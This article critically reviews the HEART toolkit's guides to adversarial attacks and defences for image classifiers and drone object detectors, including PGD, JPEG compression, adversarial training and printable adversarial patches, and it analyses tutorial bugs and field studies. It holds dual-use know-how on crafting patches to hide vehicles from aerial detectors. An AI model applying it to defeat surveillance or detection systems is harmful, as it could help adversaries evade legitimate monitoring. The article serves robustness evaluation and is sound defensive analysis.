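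Some of the scores printed in the guide are mislabelled. The clean accuracy for total variation minimisation is left over from the JPEG test, because the code reuses the same metric object. The black-box score of 0.5 listed under distillation comes from the undefended network. Total variation minimisation also scored 0.5 on the same HopSkipJump images, so it gave no measurable benefit there.

Distillation also has a poor record as a defense. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) already cited a paper titled "Defensive distillation is not robust to adversarial examples".

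ART also supplies the guide's detector, a small network that learns to tell clean images from attacked ones. It flagged all 12 PGD images and none of the clean ones, but those were the images it was trained on. It flagged only 3 of the 12 HopSkipJump images. That result may understate the detector's ability, because the attack used the same weak settings as in the black-box guide and may have left most photos unchanged.

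The last defence in the guide is certified, meaning it comes with a mathematical guarantee against attacks within a stated limit. HEART has its own wrapper for this defence, which retrains a vision transformer, a type of image network. The retrained model had an accuracy of 0.90 on ten photos with an adversarial patch. That figure covers only one attack, and the guide doesn't report the share of photos for which the guarantee holds.

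The guide calls adversarial training the "gold standard" defence. It looks for network parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + ρ, y), where the maximum is over every perturbation ρ within the budget. In practice, PGD searches for a harmful ρ for each training image, and an ordinary training step then adjusts θ to reduce the resulting loss. HEART's *Glossary* describes Madry's protocol, which uses PGD this way, as the first successful adversarial training algorithm for image classifiers.

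HEART's example is a poor demonstration of retraining. The guide trains and tests on the same 12 photos. Robust accuracy on the images attacked before retraining rises from 0.33 to 0.58, but it is 0.33 again when PGD attacks the retrained network.

Training may not have changed the network's weights. The code creates the optimiser, which updates the weights, for the original network and then makes a copy to train, so the optimiser would still be linked to the original. The scores could change anyway, because ResNet-18's normalisation layers update their running averages during training. Engineers adapting this code can avoid the problem by creating the optimiser after copying the network.

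Adversarial training works much better at full scale. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with the standard AutoAttack. The most robust model for CIFAR-10, a set of small images with ten labels, classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack at a budget of 8/255. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 46.7% under attack at a budget of 4/255.

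These gains came with lower clean accuracy. The ImageNet models averaged 8.5 percentage points below ordinary networks with the same architecture. For the truck classifier, a similar drop would mean more mistakes on every flight, even when nobody attacks it.

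## Testing object detectors with HEART

An object detector finds each object in a picture separately. For a drone photo of a road with two trucks and a car, it might return three boxes, each with a label and a confidence score from 0 to 1. An attack can make the detector miss a truck, mislabel it, put its box in the wrong place or report objects that aren't there.

HEART's detector code lists 16 models from three families. Eight are versions of YOLO (YOLOv3 to YOLO12), which predicts all its boxes in one pass over the image. Four are versions of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then classifies each region. The other four belong to DETR (Detection Transformer), which uses a transformer network to predict a fixed number of candidate boxes. An engineer can supply a network or give a model's name, in which case HEART downloads trained weights. YOLOv6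 may fail to load by name, because it is listed as "yolov6n" but the code that handles it checks for "yolo6n".

A detector that loads correctly may still be poorly suited to the images. In HEART's guide *How to Load Different Object Detectors*, a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photos, found only a few objects in drone photos, and some of those detections were wrong. The guide recommends further training on drone images.

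### How mAP scores a detector

Scoring a detector starts with deciding whether a predicted box matches a reference box. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the reference box around a truck is 100 pixels wide and 50 high. A predicted box of the same size, 20 pixels too far right, shares 4,000 of the 6,000 pixels they cover, so its IoU is 0.67. A box 40 pixels too far right has an IoU of 0.43. HEART's examples require an IoU of 0.5 and the same label, so only the first box can count as a match.

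Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a reference box, and recall is the share of reference boxes that the detector finds. The metric goes through the predictions for each label from most to least confident and recalculates precision and recall after each one. Suppose the photos contain four trucks, and the detector's "truck" predictions are right, right, wrong and right, in that order. After two predictions, precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.5. After all four, both are 0.75.

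TorchMetrics' *Mean-Average-Precision (mAP)* defines average precision as the area under the precision-recall curve. HEART's examples sample this curve at 11 recall levels, from 0 to 1. For the trucks, precision is 1.0 at the six levels up to 0.5, 0.75 at the next two, and 0 at the last three, which the detector never reaches. The average is 7.5/11, or 0.68.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all n labels:

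mAP = (1/n) Σ APᵢ

Each label has equal weight. If a dataset contains one bus and 200 cars, missing the bus costs as much as missing every car.

### How a patch attack works

PGD changes the whole image slightly, whereas a patch attack changes one small region as much as it likes. The attack repeats three steps:

1. Paste the patch into a training image, at a randomly chosen position, size or angle.
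2. Compute how each pixel of the patch affects the model's loss.
3. Change the patch to raise the loss, and keep its colours within the valid range.

The attack searches for the patch P that maximises the average loss L(A(P, x, t), y) over images x and random transformations t, where A pastes the transformed patch into the image. A targeted attack minimises the loss instead, as with PGD. HEART's *Overview* compares this to training a network, except that the patch changes while the model's weights stay fixed. Like a trained network, the patch can overfit, so the engineer should test it on images that were not used to make it.

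Whole-image noise is hard to use outside a computer. An adversary would have to control the colour of the road and trees as well as the truck, and the camera could wipe out changes of a few brightness steps through noise and blur. A patch can be printed on a sheet, and its strong colours are more likely to survive the camera's noise and blur. The random transformations prepare the patch for changes in the drone's height or direction.

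HEART's *How To Simulate Patch Attacks* uses ART's patch attack on a DETR detector. It begins with a circular patch 50 pixels wide in the corner of an 800-by-800 photo, covering about 0.3% of the picture. Later examples enlarge the patch to 150 pixels, move it towards the middle and make it square, so that it covers 3.5%. During optimisation, the patch varies between half and full size, but it stays in the same position and isn't rotated. An engineer testing a patch for a truck's roof would need to vary its position and rotation, because the truck moves through the drone's field of view.

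A patch can also lower a score simply by covering objects. The guide warns about this, and HEART's overview recommends masking or blurring the same area for comparison. The guide runs the detector on the patched photo and reports some differences in the boxes, but it doesn't include this control or compute a score.

Patches also work on classifiers. HEART's white-box guide optimises a circular patch up to 45 pixels wide for ten xView photos, which are 224 pixels on each side. The patch fails on photos of buildings but pushes photos of other classes towards the label "building". The attack is untargeted, so nobody chose that label. The network probably associates the patch's pattern, which is the same in every photo, with buildings. The guide shows only three patched photos, gives no accuracy figure, and applies the patch only to photos used to optimise it.

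HEART's reference card *Patch Attack* reports that accuracy on aerial photos fell from 81.67% to 66.67% in a test of 50 photos and from 78.17% to 72.17% in a test of 100. However, the table lists the attack as PGD, so these figures may not measure the effect of patches.

### The drone tutorial's three scores

In HEART's *DoD Tutorial*, the engineer Amelia tests a DETR detector with a ResNet-50 backbone on five photos from VisDrone, a collection of drone images. She measures mAP on the clean photos, then under PGD, then under PGD with JPEG compression as a defence:

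| Test | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Clean photos | 1.0 |
| PGD | 0.08463 |
| PGD with JPEG compression at quality 25 | 0.27401 |

The perfect clean score does not measure how well the detector recognises vehicles, and a detector that confidently mislabelled every truck would also score 1.0. Amelia runs the detector on the five photos and keeps the boxes with a confidence above 0.9 as the reference. She then runs the same detector on the same photos. Its most confident predictions match the reference boxes exactly, so it finds all of them before any less confident prediction can reduce precision.

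The tutorial nevertheless presents this score as confirmation that the model performs properly. Its output gives some reason to doubt this, because the labels listed for the clean street photos include skis, snowboard and cell phone, although some of these may come from low-confidence predictions. The tutorial attributes the snowboards detected after the attack to the attack itself, but the detector had already produced that label on clean photos.

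Scoring a detector against its own output on clean images is a reasonable way to measure how much an attack changes that output. NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* also computed mAP relative to the unperturbed detections, though a later version reports absolute mAP. Amelia would need reference boxes drawn by people to find out how many real trucks the detector misses.

The attacked score of 0.08463 is more informative because it shows that a small change to the pixels made most of the detector's confident output disappear or change. HEART's tutorial gives PGD a budget of 0.03 but only one step of 0.01, so no pixel value can change by more than a third of the budget, or about 2.5 on a scale of 255. With only five photos and equal weight for every label, the exact score could depend on a few boxes.

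A single step of PGD is also a weak test. It is equivalent to the fast gradient method, and the detector's settings make it attack only the classification part of the loss, not the positions of the boxes. At the end of the tutorial, HEART's developers describe PGD as the most powerful white-box attack and a way to understand the worst case. To test the worst case, an engineer would need to use more steps and check that adding further steps no longer lowered the score.

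### JPEG compression as a defence

JPEG compression stores the fine detail of an image less precisely than its broad shapes, so it can remove much of PGD's noise. Lower quality settings discard more detail. At quality 25, the tutorial's score rises from 0.08463 to 0.27401, which would still leave most of the damage in place.

The code printed in the tutorial raises doubts about even this improvement. After computing the first attacked score, Amelia runs the detector on the attacked photos and saves the results as `detections`, overwriting the clean results. In the next part, HEART's code uses `detections` to build the reference boxes for the defended detector. If IBM obtained 0.27401 by running the code as printed, the figure measures how closely the defended detector reproduces the undefended detector's output under attack, including its mistakes, so a defence that restored the clean output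 perfectly could score badly.

Changing the reference boxes would also affect the attack. HEART's attacks take their labels from the dataset, so PGD would probably push the detector away from its earlier mistakes instead of away from its clean output. Saving the clean boxes under a separate name and using them for both scores would solve both problems.

The pictures are better evidence for the defence, because the printed code does run the defended detector on the attacked photos before drawing its boxes. Amelia saw an improvement in two photos, against a weak attack. Compression removed false "person" boxes from one and false "snowboard" boxes from the other, where it also brought back detections of people, cars and trucks that the attack had hidden.

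HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* uses a stronger version of PGD, with 15 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.1. Under attack, the detector reported a teddy bear and a backpack that weren't in the photo. Compression at quality 75 restored some correct detections, but false ones remained. The guide reports that much of the detector's performance returned at quality 15, based on a visual check of one photo. It warns that a stronger attack might get around the defence.

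Compression can also make a detector less accurate when nobody is attacking it. dpEmu's *Object detection*, a case study of errors in image data, measured YOLOv3's mAP on compressed images at an IoU of 0.5. The score fell from 0.522 at quality 40 to 0.493 at quality 25, 0.421 at quality 15 and 0.312 at quality 10. The setting that helped most in HEART's guide could therefore reduce accuracy in ordinary use, but the guide doesn't measure this because it never scores the defended detector on clean photos.

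### Why a defence needs its own attack

In both JPEG examples, as in most of HEART's classifier tests, PGD attacks the undefended model. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account and could search for a perturbation that still works after compression.

HEART's overview illustrates adaptive attacks with a defence that rejects any prediction with a confidence below 0.8. An ordinary attack might change "truck" to "building" with a confidence of 0.6, and the defence would catch it. An adaptive attack adds the condition that the wrong label must score above 0.8.

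Adaptive attacks also help expose defences that merely make a model's gradients useless. HEART's overview cites a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, which showed that attacks on defended models often fail for this reason. It also cites a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks as evidence that models are hard to defend.

JPEG compression can cause this problem. It rounds numbers, and a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded result the same, so the gradient is zero or undefined. HEART's tutorial says that Amelia should ideally attack the full defended model, but that this isn't currently possible because gradients don't pass back through the compression.

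A standard way around this is to compress the image when computing the model's output, but treat the compression as if it changed nothing when computing the gradient. This approximation often works because a compressed image closely resembles the original. An engineer could also use an attack that needs no gradients, or average the effects of many small random changes. HEART's tutorial tries none of these methods, and its closing part states that JPEG compression carries no mathematical guarantee.

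Amelia instead switches to a patch, which the tutorial calls an adaptive attack. The reasoning is plausible, since compression should damage large areas of strong colour less than it damages faint noise. But the code optimises the patch against the undefended detector, so only the choice of attack is adapted to the defence.

The printed code also doesn't test whether the patch works. It makes a patch for one photo, then draws the boxes that the undefended detector found on the clean version of that photo. Amelia sees fewer boxes than in the defended detector's picture and concludes that the patch was effective. If the picture came from the code as printed, the patch didn't cause the missing boxes. The code also never runs the defended detector on the patched photo.

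The attack's target also seems to be a mistake. The dataset class expects a target label as its third value, but the code passes the number of photos, which is 5. Label 5 is "airplane", so the attack tries to make the detector label every detected object as an airplane. The tutorial doesn't mention this goal, and missing boxes are a poor measure of it. A proper test would run the defended detector on patched photos and count the objects labeled "airplane", with a random patch of the same size for comparison.

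### Printed patches on aerial images

Field tests with aerial cameras have been less encouraging for an attacker than HEART's reference card, which describes patches as easy to transfer to the physical world. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used ART to make patches against four versions of Faster R-CNN, then tested printed copies in the California desert. One version, trained only on COCO, scored close to zero even on clean overhead images. The team trained the others further on satellite images (xView), aircraft photos of cars (COWC) or low-altitude drone photos of a military vehicle (OATML).

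Digitally, the patches worked well. The team also added random patches of the same size, to separate the effect of the pattern from that of covering part of the picture:

| Patch added to the image | xView mAP | COWC mAP | OATML mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Random, 160 pixels wide | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Optimised, 160 pixels wide | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Random, 320 pixels wide | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
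| Optimised, 320 pixels wide | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

These scores average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which is stricter than HEART's single threshold of 0.5. A detector can also have a low mAP and still find most of the vehicles. With the larger optimised patch, the OATML detector's mAP fell from 0.71 to 0.02, but its average recall only fell from 0.77 to 0.73. The patch caused many false detections, but it would have been little help to an adversary trying to hide a truck.

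For the physical test, the team fixed printed patches to a Jeep or laid them on the ground along its route. The largest patches were four feet square. A drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

The team then looked for the cause. Close-up phone photos of the patches did produce false detections, so printing hadn't destroyed the pattern. Pasting a patch digitally into a desert image also worked, which suggests the desert scenery wasn't the problem. The most likely cause was scale. At xView's resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, a 160-pixel patch represents an area 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the printed sheet. In a separate digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect.

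Hartnett and colleagues conclude that such attacks pose no serious threat to overhead detectors with the models and methods of the time. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because they optimised all but one of the patches without randomly varying the size. The remaining patch also failed, but they varied its size only between half and double, far less than the fortyfold difference in size between the digital and printed patches.

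Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, had more success with patches designed for printing. Their target was a YOLOv3 detector with further training on COWC, and they had full access to it. Their method minimises this loss for each image:

L(P) = max(S) + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P)

S holds the detector's objectness scores, which measure its confidence that a box contains an object. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The optimisation also randomly varied the patches' size, angle, brightness and contrast.

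The study compared three placements. One patch, printed at about 1.19 by 0.84 metres, covered much of the vehicle's roof. A second design put three strips around the vehicle, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, and a third used strips on only two sides. The three-strip design worked best in digital tests, reducing objectness by up to 85.51% on average, while the roof patch worked best in physical tests, with an objectness score ratio of 0.197 to 0.343.

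If that ratio compares the vehicle's score with and without the patch, as its name suggests, the roof patch reduced the score by about 66% to 80%. A truck that normally scored 0.9 would then score between 0.18 and 0.31. The detector would miss the truck if it discarded boxes scoring below 0.5, but not if its threshold were 0.15.

According to Woo and Lee, the roof patch did better outdoors because it was consistently visible. They also simulated weather while optimising the patches, but found that this didn't necessarily improve them and could make them worse. Since the best placement on a computer wasn't the best outdoors, an engineer who used HEART to choose a single patch design for a flight test could pick the wrong one.
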